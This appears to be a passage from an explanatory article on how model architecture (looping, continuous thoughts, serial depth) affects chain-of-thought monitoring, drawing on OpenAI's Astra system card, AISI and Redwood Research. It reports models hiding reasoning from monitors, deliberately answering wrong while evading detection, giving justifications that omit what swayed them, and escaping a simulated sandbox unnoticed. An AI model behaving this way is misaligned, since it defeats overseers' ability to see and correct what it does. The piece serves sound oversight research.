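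After a looped model finishes its loop, the next position starts from the embedding of the written token, as in an ordinary model, whereas in Coconut it starts from the previous thought. A GPT-2 that looped six times and a Coconut GPT-2 with six thoughts would run through the same number of layers without writing a token. The looped model would then have to write one, while Coconut could continue with more thoughts. So Korbak and colleagues' argument that long serial reasoning has to pass through the text still holds for a looped model, although such a model can do more computation between tokens than an ordinary one.

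The two designs also differ in that a monitor for Coconut would read the decoded thoughts, which might leave out something important, while Astra's monitors read ordinary text. The vector passed around Astra's loop is a hidden state like those in the middle layers of any transformer, so it can also hold information in dark directions. Looping lets the model do more computation with that information, but it adds no decoded thoughts that could look harmless.

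### The argument about Astra's depth

Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with expletives. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out to Kahn that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and take it further.

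Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and promised to share more about the architecture later. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture.

Whether a factor of two is a lot depends on the comparison. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, adapted opaque serial depth, Google DeepMind's count of the longest chain of operations between readable steps, into a measure that companies could report. For an ordinary transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a context of T tokens, it is roughly

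depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, a d of 768 and a context of 1,024 tokens, which gives 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804. Looping through all its layers twice would double that to 1,608. Six continuous thoughts would raise it to 4,824, and 22 would raise it to 17,688. That is deeper than any open model that reasons in text, since Sheffield and colleagues found none above 17,000.

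A doubling of depth is small compared with a long chain of continuous thoughts. But depth in open models has barely grown in recent years, and Sheffield and colleagues equate even a doubling through looping with years of ordinary scaling. Pachocki's figure is therefore good evidence that Astra still has to write down long reasoning, but weaker evidence that nothing important has changed. Outsiders can't check the figure because they don't know the depth of either model.

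Even an exact figure for a model's depth would measure only how much room it has for unwritten reasoning, not which directions of the vectors it uses or whether anyone could decode them. Kshirsagar's chess model, with its four thoughts, would count as about four times as deep as its base model, yet those thoughts are almost the same for every board. Llama and Qwen have only ordinary depth and no continuous thoughts, but their dark space carries information about a passage.

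Depth can also be a misleading measure of how much reasoning a model could do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has an unusually high depth for its number of layers because it performs long chains of operations that each take very little compute. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition of depth.

### What OpenAI published about monitoring Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can detect Astra's misbehaviour from its chain of thought. In the standard tests, nobody asks the model to hide anything. A second model reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. These answers were less accurate for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra writes shorter chains of thought and sometimes none.

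Most of the gap closed when OpenAI compared similarly long chains of thought, but it remained in two of the tests. In those tests, a change the testers had made to the task shifted Astra's answers, and the justification in its chain of thought didn't mention the change.

The card also includes measurements by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, of how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing any working. AISI rated each problem by how long it would take a skilled person. The first row shows the solving time at which each model had an even chance of success.

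| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths without written working (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeyed instructions about how to write its reasoning, in chains of about 1,000 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeyed such instructions (AISI's version) | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a chain-of-thought monitor caught, after instructions to avoid detection (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | under 11% |

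AISI cautions that the first result may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. Astra was again far ahead in the institute's December figures, at about 40 minutes compared with at most about 6 for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked the model Astra which official was nicknamed the "masked man on the white horse" and told it not to think about the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right name. The text did not show how it reached the answer, though recalling a name takes little reasoning.

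Astra could not do the same with harder problems. OpenAI gave it maths problems that it needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly during a programming job and hide the answers in its code. A monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always noticed. OpenAI concludes that Astra can't hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, as Schulz and colleagues and Karpov found with other models. This is also some evidence that Astra can still do only limited computation between tokens, since a model that could solve those problems silently wouldn't have needed to write out its reasoning.

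OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server, and in some runs mentioned that a monitor was reading Astra's chain of thought but not its actions. In those runs Astra wrote much less, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions caught every attack.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That statement doesn't cover the improvement in unwritten reasoning, which OpenAI notes is correlated with this control. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of the fall in monitorability is unclear, but they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

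None of these tests examined the model's vectors, so they don't show whether vocabulary projection would reveal all, some, or none of Astra's unwritten reasoning. OpenAI lists monitoring based on a model's hidden states among the alternatives it is investigating.

### OpenAI's study of what makes models harder to monitor

On 10 November, OpenAI published a broader study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect monitoring. It used two proxies: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, which indicates how much it can do without leaving a record, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains, an ability that could let it make the record misleading.

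The researchers found that some architectural changes and lower perplexity in the base model (better prediction of ordinary text before any further training) improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI bases its prediction that monitoring will get harder on these findings, though it calls both proxies imperfect.

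This partly supports Pachocki, because better text prediction is a central aim of pretraining and would make monitoring harder even if the architecture stayed the same. It also supports the critics, because the architecture matters. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with perplexity and argues that looping can add to the effect. draganover also asks every leading laboratory to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to the length of the problems they can solve without writing out their reasoning.

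Developers can respond by watching what a model does as well as what it writes, but that has limits. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at AISI report that many of the properties that make monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of AISI's tests, as 凤凰网 describes it, asked models to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor checked only their actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. (This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it still refused to try in 64% of all runs.)

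### What companies could disclose

The reports about Astra describe looping, so they don't settle whether any laboratory has deployed continuous thoughts like Coconut's. According to Hashim, OpenAI insists that Astra does not reason in vectors instead of words. Google's DiffusionGemma is closer to Coconut in that it passes on soft tokens. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies choose to reveal about closed models.

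Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies regularly publish the range of opaque serial depths across their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. An outside body would verify the figures. It could do so without seeing the designs, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false statements. A company could also state its depths as multiples of an open model's depth, computed by the same method.

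Depth alone would miss some designs, because agents that sent each other vectors instead of text could be much harder to monitor with only a small increase in depth. Redwood therefore asks companies to disclose whether their agents communicate or store shared memories as vectors. It also suggests checking whether a new method improves performance without a chain of thought by more than is usual for a given gain in overall ability, as a second proxy.

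The proposal also includes stress tests of monitoring, in which one team prompts or fine-tunes a model to carry out a harmful side task covertly, while another tries to catch it from its chain of thought and actions. Fine-tuning matters because a model that is only prompted might hold back during the test. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

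Redwood acknowledges that this would mean giving up some intellectual property. Europe already has a channel for part of it. According to Constantin, under the EU's code of practice, the reporting that Pachocki and others asked for in their 2025 position paper becomes a filing to the EU's AI Office.

Reports of this kind would let outsiders see whether a model has room for long unwritten reasoning and whether it can evade a monitor. To learn about unread directions, they would also need to know which vectors pass from one step to the next without becoming text, how the company's monitors read those vectors, and whether training ever penalised what the monitors read. They would also need either the results of causal interventions on the vectors, such as swapping the unread part between problems, or enough access to run these tests themselves.

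Redwood's stress tests could be a useful starting point. Testers could fine-tune a model that uses continuous thoughts to pursue a side task covertly. They would then know what plan to look for, both in the decoded tokens and in the part of the thoughts that the tokens don't capture.
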